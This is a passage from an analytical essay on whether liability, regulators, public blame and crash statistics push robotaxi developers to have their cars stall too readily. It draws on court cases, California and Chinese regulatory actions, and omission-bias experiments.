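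The rule on economic loss does not protect an operator whose car delays an ambulance and leaves a patient worse off, because the patient's loss is physical. Courts dealt with a similar problem when trains blocked roads. In 1912 a freight train in Syracuse delayed fire crews for 15 minutes on their way to a burning ironworks. The train could have stopped within 40 feet, and its crew could have uncoupled the cars and opened a gap in two minutes. Andrews (1919), in *Globe M.I. S. Co. v. N.Y.C. H.R.R.R. Co.*, restored the ironworks' judgment against the railway. He wrote that trains normally had the right of way, but an emergency could reverse that.

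A railway has to know that its train is in the way before it has a duty to clear a crossing. Watson (1937), in *Felter v. Delaware & HR Corporation*, upheld a jury's award to a Pennsylvania woman whose house burned down while a train blocked the fire engine. Railway staff had seen the glow of the fire before they reached the crossing, but Watson did not think this showed they knew the train would be in the way. Their duty to clear the crossing began when the woman's son ran across the fields and told them, and the train had still not moved ten or twelve minutes later.

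Newer legal authority also supports holding people liable for getting in the way of help. In *Soldano*, a man went from one bar to another to get help, and the second bar's bartender refused to let him phone the police. The court let a case against the second bar proceed. *Barnes v. Dungan* quotes a rule from the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, that makes people liable if they intentionally prevent someone from giving necessary aid. A companion rule makes people liable if they negligently interfere with help when they know or have reason to know that it is on its way.

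A robotaxi operator would struggle to claim ignorance for long, because its cars carry microphones and cameras that can pick up sirens and flashing lights, and police can telephone the company. But the operator might owe nothing for the first few minutes if a court treated it like the Pennsylvania railway.

Proving causation is a much bigger obstacle. The Pennsylvania family could show what they lost because of the delay, since the son saw that only the back of the house was burning when he spoke to the train crew. The jury awarded $3,833 for property worth $7,942, and Watson accepted that such figures could not be exact. Patients rarely have evidence that clear. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Waymo in the Austin case blocked the street for about a minute as the ambulance tried to pass. Futurism's *Immovable Object* reported that the ambulance then backed out and took another route.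 Anyone suing Waymo would have to show which patient the ambulance would have reached sooner and how the lost time affected that patient.

A plaintiff usually has to prove that the delay more likely than not caused the death. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay cuts patients' chance of survival from 60% to 50%. Out of 100 such patients, 50 die instead of 40. The delay killed ten people, but the chance that it caused any one of the 50 deaths is only one in five, so none of the families can win. Some states allow claims for a lost chance of survival in medical cases, but Texas, where the Austin shooting took place, does not. The developer may therefore owe no damages for the most serious harm a stall can do, even if everyone agrees that the car should have moved.

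### Lawsuits over stalls in 2025 and 2026

No claim or settlement over a stall appears to have been reported in the news in 2025 or 2026. This is consistent with the obstacles above, but it is weak evidence that there were none, because insurers settle small claims privately and many local court cases go unreported.

A robotaxi that stopped in a bad place has led to a lawsuit because someone was badly hurt. According to *Waymo robotaxi stopped illegally, passenger opened door and severely injured cyclist*, a Waymo pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a cycle lane, and a passenger opened a door into a cyclist's path. The cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, sued Waymo and Alphabet for negligence, strict product liability, intentional battery and intentional infliction of emotional distress in *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (Noosha, 2025). The car was dropping someone off, so this was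 not a stall. But if it had only delayed a hundred cyclists for ten minutes, none of them would have had much of a case.

### Whether liability makes developers too careful

Economists argue that if a company pays for the harm it does to other people but receives nothing for the benefits it gives them, it will be too careful or do less of something useful. In the earlier example, a robotaxi that drives on instead of stopping saves other people $100 worth of time. They pay the company nothing for this, but if the car hits someone, the company has to pay.

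Judges use related reasoning when they reject claims for economic loss. Cuéllar quotes a warning in a draft of the Restatement that liability out of proportion to fault creates "exaggerated pressure to avoid an activity altogether". The trial judge in the gas-leak case had instead concluded that companies spend too little on preventing accidents when they do not face the full cost of them. Both can be right about the same developer, which may take too much care to avoid crashes and too little to avoid stalls.

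The main objection is that negligence law makes people pay for a crash they cause only if they were careless, and a court that judges care properly will take the benefits of driving on into account. Suppose that a stall causes $100 of delay, of which the developer bears $10, and that a crash causes $1 million of harm, which the developer pays in full if it was negligent, with no other penalty. If driving on carries a 1 in 50,000 chance of a crash, the expected harm is $20, which is less than the $100 of delay avoided. Driving on is then reasonable, so the developer would owe nothing for a crash and has no reason to make the car stop. If the chance is above 1 in 10,000, driving on is negligent, and the developer would rather lose $10 on a stall than face expected damages of more than $100. Its cars therefore stop exactly when they should, even though it bears only a tenth of the harm from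 stalls.

This works only if juries judge accurately. If they wrongly find negligence in half of the crashes where driving on was reasonable, a risk of 1 in 50,000 costs the developer $10 on average, as much as a stall does. The developer then sets its threshold at a fifth of what it should be. If juries make the mistake only one time in ten, the distortion disappears. In this example, mistakes distort the threshold only if the error rate exceeds b, so even rare mistakes can matter when b is close to zero.

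There is some reason to expect such mistakes. The jury sees an injured person, but nobody testifies about the 15 minutes that other drivers would have lost if the car had stopped. Under the consumer-expectations test in product liability, the jury may not weigh the delay at all. Widen and Koopman's proposal could make such mistakes less frequent, because a developer could defend itself by showing that a competent human would also have driven on. Few if any robotaxi crashes have reached a jury verdict, so there is no good estimate of how often juries would get this wrong.

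## Comparing what regulators did after crashes and after stalls

Even if lawsuits seldom make a developer pay for delay, regulators could still penalize it. In the model, penalties after a crash add to R, and penalties after a stall add to b. Three agencies matter most in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's driverless cars may use public roads, the California Public Utilities Commission licenses them to carry passengers, and NHTSA investigates safety defects. San Francisco can complain to all three but can't suspend a permit.

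The table lists the best-known American cases from 2022 to 2026. The first three involve crashes or dangerous driving, and the rest involve stalls.

| Event | Reported harm | Official response | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Cruise crashes, 17 August 2023 | One passenger hurt, not severely | DMV asked for a smaller fleet the next day | Half its San Francisco fleet |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, 2 October 2023 | Pedestrian run over, then dragged 20 feet | DMV suspended its driverless permits after 22 days | All driverless service in California, then nationwide; $2.1 million in fines |
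| Waymo cars enter freeway roadworks and try to pass a police block, 5 and 6 November 2026 | None | DMV barred Waymo from freeways 5 days after the second incident | Freeway service in California, then nationwide |
| Nearly 60 Cruise cars stall, 28 June 2022 | Traffic jams | DMV arranged a meeting | No penalty reported |
| 92 unplanned stops, mostly by Cruise cars, May to December 2022 | Blocked traffic and public transport | Commission let Cruise expand in August 2023 | None |
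| Cruise immobilisations, under federal inquiry from December 2022 | No crash or injury in the cases reviewed | NHTSA closed the inquiry after 20 months | No recall for stalls |
| Waymo stalls in a power cut, 20 December 2025 | Congestion, some emergency vehicles obstructed | DMV and commission made inquiries | About a day's service |
| Dozens of Waymos stuck, 4 July 2026 | Long traffic jams, no injuries reported | Mayor asked the state for new standards within two weeks | Towing and bad publicity |

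### Restrictions after crashes and dangerous driving

In August 2023 the DMV acted before it knew who was at fault. Cruise said its car had a green light when an emergency vehicle hit it in a junction. KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* (2023) adds that the emergency vehicle had moved into the oncoming lane to get round a red light. Another Cruise car, with no passenger, collided with a vehicle the same night. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet until the investigation was over, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

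The October case was much worse. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car ran over her while braking hard, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, reaching 7 miles per hour. The suspension left Cruise with only its permit for testing with a safety driver. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Cruise then grounded nearly 1,000 cars across the country.

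Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* attributes Cruise's eventual closure to the loss of the permit, but that was probably not the only cause. General Motors lost $732 million on Cruise in the third quarter of 2023, according to The Robot Report (2023), and that quarter ended two days before the dragging.

California barred Waymo from state freeways after incidents that caused no injuries or collisions. Three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, and the next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard", according to Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard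 to Public Safety’* (2026).

The order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The order lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem, and appeared to still be in force in early December 2026.

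### Meetings and inquiries after stalls

The Cruise cars that stalled on 28 June 2022 had lost contact with a company server. As many as 20 jammed downtown San Francisco, some in crosswalks. WIRED reported that, six weeks earlier, Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet. The DMV said it would meet the company to "gather additional information". Cruise kept its permits and applied that December to run its paid driverless service throughout the city at all hours.

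San Francisco objected to the application and cited the 92 unplanned stops, which people had reported in 911 calls. In *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the California Public Utilities Commission agreed that stops in unsafe places were hazards but called the city's evidence "anecdotes". The commission had set no performance standard that a company could fail by stalling too often. On 10 August 2023 it approved the expansion without limiting the fleet's size, and eight days later the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

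Two different agencies made the decisions, so they are not a direct comparison between stalls and crashes, although the timing makes them look like one. The commission was also sceptical of the city's crash figures, which covered only about 790,000 miles of driving. But its demand for better evidence did make concerns about stalls harder to support, because companies had to report collisions and did not yet have to report unplanned stops.

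The federal inquiry began with crashes too. NHTSA (2022) had received reports of three crashes, with two injuries, in which Cruise cars had braked hard. IndustryWeek reported that the agency added immobilised cars to the inquiry because they could strand passengers and make other drivers swerve, perhaps into oncoming traffic.

When NHTSA closed its inquiry in August 2024, its *ODI Resume* (2024) concluded that the danger from an immobilised car depended heavily on its location and visibility. None of the immobilisations the agency reviewed had led to a crash or injury. Hard braking had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Cruise issued a recall for unexpected braking but not for stalls.

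Some of that braking was excess caution, since the recall covered cars that braked for a danger they had wrongly perceived. A developer can get into trouble for a needless stop if someone hits the car or gets hurt. This gives the developer a reason to prevent sudden stops, but much less reason to shorten a stall that only holds up traffic.

After the December 2025 power cut, the DMV and the commission said they were looking into what happened. Waymo had halted its service and resumed it a day later. At a commission conference on 9 January, a Waymo representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". He declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. At a city hearing in March, San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen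 Carroll, complained that police officers and firefighters were having to move the cars themselves.

The stranding on 4 July 2026 followed a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some of the Waymos stood in the road so long that they needed a tow. Most of the pressure afterwards came from politicians with no power over Waymo's permits. Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, was drafting a fee for cars that impede emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The fire department had 31 internal reports of incidents with driverless cars, and its deputy chief was raising them with the companies.

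Mayor Daniel Lurie first said that the companies needed to do better but that he had seen improvements. About a week later, he wrote to California's transportation secretary to ask for statewide standards. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that he wanted an override that works when emergency crews need to move a car, more openness around major events, and proof that a fleet can cope with a large incident. Lurie summarized the last demand as "prove it before you deploy it", according to Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026), which noted that he did not seem to be seeking a full ban at major events.

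On 28 July Congressman Kevin Mullin, with Lurie beside him, proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). The bill would also set standard procedures for driverless cars that come across fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*).

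After the power cut, Philip Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Lurie was still asking for similar proof seven months later, which suggests that the state had not required it. In mid-November Waymo said it was operating normally on California's surface streets, so neither mass stall seems to have led to a lasting restriction on its city service.

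### Cruise's punishment for what it left out

The three fines against Cruise were for poor disclosure, not for injuring the pedestrian. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the company paid the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. Cruise had offered $75,000, and the commission asked why it should not pay the larger sum. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Prosecutors announced a further $500,000 criminal fine in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Together the fines were about 0.3% of what General Motors had lost on Cruise in one quarter, so the suspension mattered far more.

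The suspension is harder to attribute to a single cause, because the DMV gave unsafe performance and misrepresentation as separate grounds. It accused Cruise of showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise insisted that it had shown the complete video, but the Highway Patrol backed the DMV, CalMatters (2023) reported. The DMV received a full copy on 13 October and suspended the permits 11 days later. If Cruise had been open from the start, it might have kept its permits or lost them sooner.

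Concealment can't explain the other two restrictions, because the DMV does not seem to have accused either company of hiding anything before it cut Cruise's fleet in August 2023 or barred Waymo from freeways.

Disclosure rules may also contribute to the imbalance. The federal order that Cruise broke requires detailed reports of crashes. Waymo declined to say publicly how many of its cars had stalled, and no penalty for this has been reported. Waymo's open refusal is very different from Cruise's false report, and Waymo may have given the commission the figures in private. But a company that has to describe every crash in detail, and few of its stalls, can be penalized in more ways over a crash.

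### A dragging caused by an attempt to pull over

The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while pulling over to get out of traffic. The prosecutors said it had not detected that she was underneath it. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor collision with another vehicle, and it is what other drivers usually want a stopped robotaxi to do. Koopman told Michigan Public that most human drivers would have found out where the pedestrian was before moving. Here the car should have stayed in its lane and blocked traffic.

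The case is therefore weak evidence that regulators prefer a stall to an equally harmful crash, because the harms here were far from equal. It does show how a penalty could lead to more stalls. A developer that wanted to rule out another dragging could keep its cars still after any contact until a person had checked them. That would be safer when someone is under the car but would lengthen the stall when nobody is.

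### Whether the harm justifies the difference

Cruise paid the pedestrian $8 million, according to SFist (2024). At $13.30 an hour, that equals about 600,000 hours of delay. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks in July 2026, and robotaxis would have had to delay 100,000 of them by six hours each to do as much harm. None of the stalls in the table is likely to have caused nearly that much delay, so regulators had good reason to treat the dragging as far more serious.

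Waymo's record in 2026 allows a closer comparison, because neither the freeway incidents nor the July stranding injured anyone. The stranding held up many people, while the freeway incidents apparently did little harm. But regulators also have to consider what could have happened. Suppose each of the three cars that entered the roadworks had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a worker, an invented figure. At $9.4 million per death, the expected harm is $28,200, equivalent to about 2,100 hours of delay. The July stranding would have done as much harm if it had held up about 1,000 people for two hours each. If the chance was 1 in 100, it would have had to hold up more than 10,000 people for that long.

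No published estimate of either quantity is known. Heavy crowds and a closed bridge contributed to the July jam, so Waymo was responsible for only part of the delay. The harsher response to the freeway incidents may or may not have been proportionate.

The DMV also had to consider that earlier corrections had failed, since Waymo's cars had entered roadworks again after the restrictions in May. But the July stranding was also a repeat, less than seven months after the power cut, and it led to requests and proposals. The responses may have differed partly because a freeway ban is easy to define and leaves the rest of the service running, while a restriction aimed at mass stalls would have to keep cars off city streets during emergencies or big events. Bryant Walker Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that this could work as a short-term measure in some situations, but that people such as hospital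 staff still need to get to work.

### A mass stall that did halt expansion

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to more cities.

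The freeze on expansion is the clearest counterexample to the claim that stalls cost developers little, because it could cost a company whose value depends on growth far more than any of Cruise's fines. It may still be a weak deterrent for each company, because it also stopped Baidu's competitors from growing. Baidu bore only part of the cost of its own stall, and a competitor would have lost out even if it had spent heavily on preventing stalls.

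### How much weight the cases can bear

All three restrictions in the table came from one agency and affected two companies. One involved a dispute over concealment, and all but the freeway bar involved an injury. The cut to Cruise's fleet may have been partly a response to stalls, because the DMV referred to "recent concerning incidents", which could include them.

Famous cases also exaggerate the average penalty. When the commission approved Cruise's expansion, the company had reported five collisions under its driverless permit, none with injuries, and the commission described its safety record as good. Minor crashes like these lower R, so R could be modest even though the worst crash helped to end a company.

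The evidence that regulators responded faster to crashes than to stalls is stronger than the evidence that they responded more severely relative to the harm done. After crashes or dangerous driving, California's DMV restricted a fleet within days or weeks, in one case before it had established the facts. After stalls, American officials mostly asked for information and worked on general rules, including California's new penalties for blocking first responders. A developer deciding in these years how readily its cars should stop had good reason to think that one bad crash could take them off the road within a month, but little reason to think that a stall would.

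## Testing whether people blame machines less for doing nothing

A developer can lose customers and political goodwill over a crash even if no court or regulator acts. The argument about public blame assumes that omission bias, the habit of judging harmful inaction more leniently than harmful action, extends to machines. Psychologists have tested for this bias in studies involving parents, doctors and a fictional robot in a coal mine. Most experiments on driverless cars instead test whether people judge machines more harshly than human drivers.

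### The vaccination experiments

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu, but its side effects might kill some children. Each subject marked the highest death rate among vaccinated children, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would vaccinate at any rate up to 9. The average answer was about 5.5, and it hardly changed when the question was about a law requiring vaccination. In the earlier model's terms, these subjects chose to do nothing at little more than half the risk that would have justified it.

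General caution about risk doesn't explain this. In another version, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so vaccinated children could still die of the flu. Subjects would then accept about 7 deaths in 10,000. They were more willing to accept a child's death from the disease than from the vaccine.

Missing information made subjects more reluctant to act. Ritov and Baron told them that 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to fatal side effects, but that no test could show which ones. The average answer fell to about 4.4, although the extra fact did not change any child's overall risk. A robotaxi that stops because it cannot interpret a scene also lacks information. Unlike the parents, it can sometimes get more by waiting, but people may approve of the wait even when it provides no new information.

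In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) compared harmful acts with harmful omissions that had the same motives, intentions and consequences. Subjects often rated the omission as less immoral, and these ratings were associated with a belief that omissions do not cause outcomes. Ritov and Baron describe one of the choices, between a treatment with a 15% risk of death and an untreated disease with a 20% risk. In 13% of cases, subjects chose no treatment, explaining that they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. When the treatment was the riskier option, they preferred it in only 2% of cases.

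If people forgive omissions because they don't see them as causes, they may be less forgiving of a stalled robotaxi than of a failure to treat a disease. The disease itself causes the death, whereas a robotaxi stopped across a fire station's exit is visibly what delays the fire engine.

Only about 20 people answered the main vaccination questions in these experiments. Ritov and Baron wrote that most subjects in this research showed no bias, though a substantial minority can influence public policy. They also cited evidence that the bias reverses when the decision-maker holds a position of responsibility, as a robotaxi operator arguably does. A later critique, *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argues that the research had not convincingly shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias.

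The difference in blame has nevertheless reappeared in larger experiments that did not involve vaccines, and it has a parallel in the courts. According to Ritov and Baron, the Sabin polio vaccine was safer overall than the Salk vaccine, but it occasionally caused polio, whereas the Salk vaccine sometimes failed to prevent it. Courts had held Sabin's producer liable for polio cases caused by the vaccine, but nobody had sued the producer of the Salk vaccine.

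### A robot at a railway switch

Bertram Malle and colleagues adapted the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In their version, a train without brakes is about to kill four miners. Some participants read about a repairman who can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. Others read the same story with "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in his place. All participants then learn whether the repairman or robot switched the train, and rate how much blame he or it deserves. The experiments vary both who decides and whether they act, so they are directly relevant to omission bias in machines.

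*May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Scheutz and Malle) reports the result of an early American study. For *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) ran the switch story in Japan, then tried a variation in both Japan and the United States. In the variation, the man or robot stops the train by opening a chute, and one worker falls to his death. The table gives average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

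| Experiment | Person acts | Person does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early American study, reported by Scheutz and Malle | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan, switch | 38 | 22 | 36 | 30 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and United States, chute | 41 | 14 | 42 | 24 |

People blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing, but the difference was modest. Among the 1,134 people analysed in the chute experiment, robots drew 0.36 standard deviations more blame than humans for inaction, and the difference was not significant among the Americans alone. Komatsu and colleagues also cite a series of studies with over 3,000 Americans, in which replacing the person with a robot changed the gap between how people judged acting and not acting by an average of 0.25 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions.

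This finding weakens the claim about robotaxis but does not refute it. A developer deciding when its cars should stop compares the blame for a car that drives on with the blame for a car that stands still. It has little reason to care how people would judge a human driver in the same situation. In every row of the table, people blamed the robot more for acting than for doing nothing, even though one person died if it acted and four died if it didn't. In the chute experiment, the gap was 27 points for a person and 19 for a robot, so the bias shrank by less than a third.

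Some other results count more strongly against the claim. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, describe an earlier study in which people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing than for acting. In the same study, people showed the usual bias towards a humanlike robot and an AI without a body, blaming them more for acting. A robotaxi looks like a machine, but people may think of its driver as an AI, so it is unclear which result applies.

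Starr and colleagues ran their own experiment on a robot or human assistant who only advises the repairman. After exclusions, between 71 and 77 people judged each version. A robot that advised doing nothing received a blame rating of 5.3 out of 10, compared with 3.4 for a human who gave the same advice. A robot that advised acting received 4.2. The evidence that the robot's advice affected how much people blamed it was inconclusive.

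Blame also depends on the details of the story. Scheutz and Malle rewrote it for 199 people so that hitting the single miner slows the train, which makes his death the means of saving the others. People gave about 42 points of blame for acting and 22 for doing nothing, whether a man or a robot made the decision. The original story is the better guide to driving, because if a robotaxi drives on through roadworks and hits a worker, the injury is a side effect.

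It is unclear why people expect more from a robot. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which covers eight experiments with 3,752 people, offers some evidence against the explanation that they want machines to save as many lives as possible. When every option was a rescue, participants thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. According to the abstract, the preference for robots that save the greater number had appeared specifically where the alternative was inaction. People may dislike seeing a capable machine do nothing, in which case they would have little goodwill toward stalled robotaxis.

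Some of these blame figures leave out people who refused to blame a robot. In the chute experiment, the researchers excluded a quarter of the Americans who had read about a robot, and Starr and colleagues excluded 39% of those with a robot adviser. Some of the people Komatsu and colleagues excluded had shifted the blame from the robot to its designers. Those answers may matter most to a developer, because it loses business when people blame it, whatever they think of the car.

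### Crashes with and without a human driver

The best-known driving experiments describe one crash and vary only whether a human or a machine was driving. They measure prejudice against machines, which need not affect the choice between stopping and driving on. Suppose people blame a robotaxi a fifth more than a human driver for anything that goes wrong, and this raises the developer's costs from crashes and from the harm stalled cars cause other people by a fifth each. The ratio of the developer's threshold to society's stays the same. Extra blame makes the cars stop more readily only if it increases blame for crashes by a larger proportion than blame for stalls.

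In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024), 2,647 participants read about a collision at a busy junction between another car and either a human-driven taxi or a self-driving car. When they had few details, participants gave the self-driving car 64 points of blame out of 100 and the taxi driver 60, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. The difference disappeared after they read five more facts about the crash.

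One of those facts was whether the driver or car had tried to prevent the collision. Trying reduced blame, and in the 14 most-blamed of the 64 versions of the story, the driver or car had not tried. Every version ends in a collision, so this is not a test of action against inaction. But braking is the most obvious way for a car to try, so a developer could expect less blame for a crash if its car was already stopping. By the same reasoning, a stalled car that doesn't try to clear the way for an ambulance could be blamed more.

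Stojilović and colleagues also asked about the companies involved. People gave the taxi company 68 points when the car drove itself and 35 when an employee drove. That difference, 1.05 standard deviations, is much larger than any found for the car itself. The self-driving car's programmer got 71 points. These results support the assumption that blame reaches the developer, but nobody in the experiment judged a company whose car had merely blocked the road.

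In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, people blamed the automated vehicle more than the human driver in five of six accident scenarios. They blamed the human more in the sixth, and a follow-up experiment linked this to how foreseeable the accident was to a human. Stojilović and colleagues describe what appears to be the same scenario, in which a car passes a stopped bus and hits pedestrians crossing in front of the bus. People expect a human driver to have guessed that pedestrians might be there.

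That exception is the driving studies' best support for the idea that people would forgive a stall. People may not expect software to understand a police officer's hand signals, so they may blame it less than a human who failed to respond to them. They could still blame the company for putting such software on the road.

*Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) tested 360 people on road dilemmas in which a vehicle either hits an obstacle and kills the person inside, or hits and kills one or more pedestrians. Participants found either choice easier to justify when a human driver made it than when a driverless car did. In a second experiment, naming the car Alina and describing it as having a mind narrowed the difference. Doing nothing was not an option in these dilemmas, so the results cannot show whether there is an omission bias.

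*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reviews several other studies. In four experiments by Liu and Du, people blamed automation more than a human for a crash and thought the victim deserved more compensation. But Awad and colleagues found that when a human and a machine share control of a car and both make errors, people blame the machine less. A robotaxi has nobody on board to share control with, although a remote agent who gives bad advice might attract some of the blame in a similar way. Neither team compared blame for a crash with blame for an equally harmful stall.

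### An experiment with judges

Rachlinski and Wistrich also ran two experiments with 967 judges, most from American state courts. In both, a taxi hits a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building fools either the human driver or the car's sensors. The same company owns the taxi in each version, so the judges had no reason to think one defendant was richer than the other.

In the experiment on fault, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. The 518 judges who answered assigned the taxi an average of 52% of the fault when it drove itself and 43% when a human drove, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. In those states, a pedestrian who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing. Under that rule, 67% of the judges' answers would have let her recover something when the taxi drove itself, compared with 51% when a human drove.

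The other experiment asked judges to set damages for pain and suffering after the company had accepted full liability. For identical injuries, the average award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. The median was $100,000 in both cases, so the gap in averages comes from the extremes. For example, 6% of judges awarded nothing against the self-driving taxi, compared with 13% against the human-driven one. The gap in averages was much larger among judges who identified as Republicans than among Democrats.

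In the earlier invented example, awards 29% higher would lower the developer's threshold by only about 13%. Each crash cost the developer $500,000 for its half of the harm and another $500,000 in extra penalties, and its threshold was a tenth of society's. Raising the first amount by 29%, to $645,000, brings the total to $1,145,000 and lowers the threshold to about 0.087 of society's. Juries or judges might also make the developer pay more when a stall injures someone, which would offset some of this drop.

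Rachlinski and Wistrich varied only whether a human or a machine was driving. In their experiment on fault, the taxi's mistake was failing to brake, which is arguably an omission. No judge saw a version in which the taxi stopped needlessly.

### Anger at slow cars

Of these studies, the closest to the case of a stopped car is an experiment on annoying driving by Tingting Li and colleagues, which Rachlinski and Wistrich summarise. Li and colleagues found that behaviour such as driving slowly made people angrier when a robot did it than when a human did. If the same is true of stopping, people do not excuse a machine for being cautious.

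But this again compares humans with machines. A commuter can be furious with a robotaxi that blocks the road and still trust its operator more than a company whose car has hit a cyclist. Anger also fades, so a developer may be able to wait it out if no regulator acts on it.

General surveys don't settle the matter either. One that Rachlinski and Wistrich cite, from before robotaxis were common, found that 63% of American drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, and that 46% would feel less safe sharing the road with one. These answers are about safety. To learn how stalls affect a company's reputation, researchers would have to ask the same people about both crashes and blocked streets, and about what they would want done after each, since asking about stalls alone would show only that people dislike them.

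### What a direct experiment would vary

The mine stories differ from a stall in ways that could bias a comparison in either direction. Switching the train is certain to kill someone, whereas a robotaxi that drives on usually takes a very small risk. This makes acting look worse in the mine than on the road. The runaway train is also already heading for the four miners, while a stalled robotaxi is itself the obstacle, which probably makes doing nothing look better in the mine. But four people die in the mine stories when nobody acts, while most stalls only make people late, and readers may find that much easier to overlook, even when a thousand people each lose an hour.

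An experiment could test this directly by asking participants to read about a taxi that reaches roadworks with confusing cones. Some would read about a human driver and others about a robotaxi. In one version, the taxi drives on and hits a worker, who loses a leg. In the other, it stops and blocks an ambulance, and the patient loses a leg because of the delay. Since the harm is equal, the difference in blame between the two robotaxi stories would measure any bias towards blaming robotaxis less for stopping. The stories with a human driver would show whether stopping reduces blame more for machines or for people.

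A further version should replace the patient's injury with ordinary delay. At $13.30 an hour, about 75,000 hours of lost time equals $1 million of harm. If people judge the ambulance case as harshly as the collision but see little wrong with the lost hours, they are discounting harm spread over many people, and omission bias explains little. The distinction matters because publishing the total delay might correct the discounting but would not change how people feel about acts and omissions.

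Several other details would be worth varying:

- Whether a competent human would have driven on. People may excuse a stop for a failed sensor but not one that any learner could have avoided.
- How long the car stays stopped and whether the company is trying to move it, since effort reduced blame in the crash experiment.
- Whether any harm occurs. Some participants should learn only the risks, because most decisions to stop or drive on injure nobody.

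Participants should judge the company as well as the car, and the analysis should include people who think a car cannot deserve blame. All participants should also say how much compensation the company owes, whether it should keep its permit and whether they would ride with it again. These answers would help to estimate what a crash and a stall each cost a developer, which blame ratings alone cannot show. City officials and judges would be useful participants alongside the general public, because their opinions can lead to penalties.

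The experiment would need about 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between robotaxis and human drivers as big as the average in the American trolley studies. If the difference is only as big as in the chute experiment, it would need about 1,400.

Ritov and Baron's method could also measure the public's threshold for stopping. Participants would read that 10 in every 10,000 emergency patients die because robotaxis stop when in doubt and block the way. If the cars drove on instead, those patients would live, but some of the same 10,000 would die in collisions. Participants would mark the highest number of collision deaths they would accept. If the average were again about 5.5, a developer that followed public opinion would set its cars to stop at a collision risk little more than half the threshold that minimises deaths, even if it faced no threat from lawsuits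 or regulators.

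## Checking whether crash statistics reward stopping

Few people see a robotaxi crash or stall, so officials and passengers judge a fleet partly by published figures, most of which count crashes. A developer that wants a good crash record may make its cars stop too readily, because stopping can prevent a crash and the crash count doesn't include the delay it causes. Whether this happens depends on what the figures include and how developers use them.

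### What companies have to report

American crash figures for robotaxis start with the Standing General Order, the federal reporting rule that Cruise broke in 2023. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi counts as involved if it hits something, or if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's impact, for example by braking.

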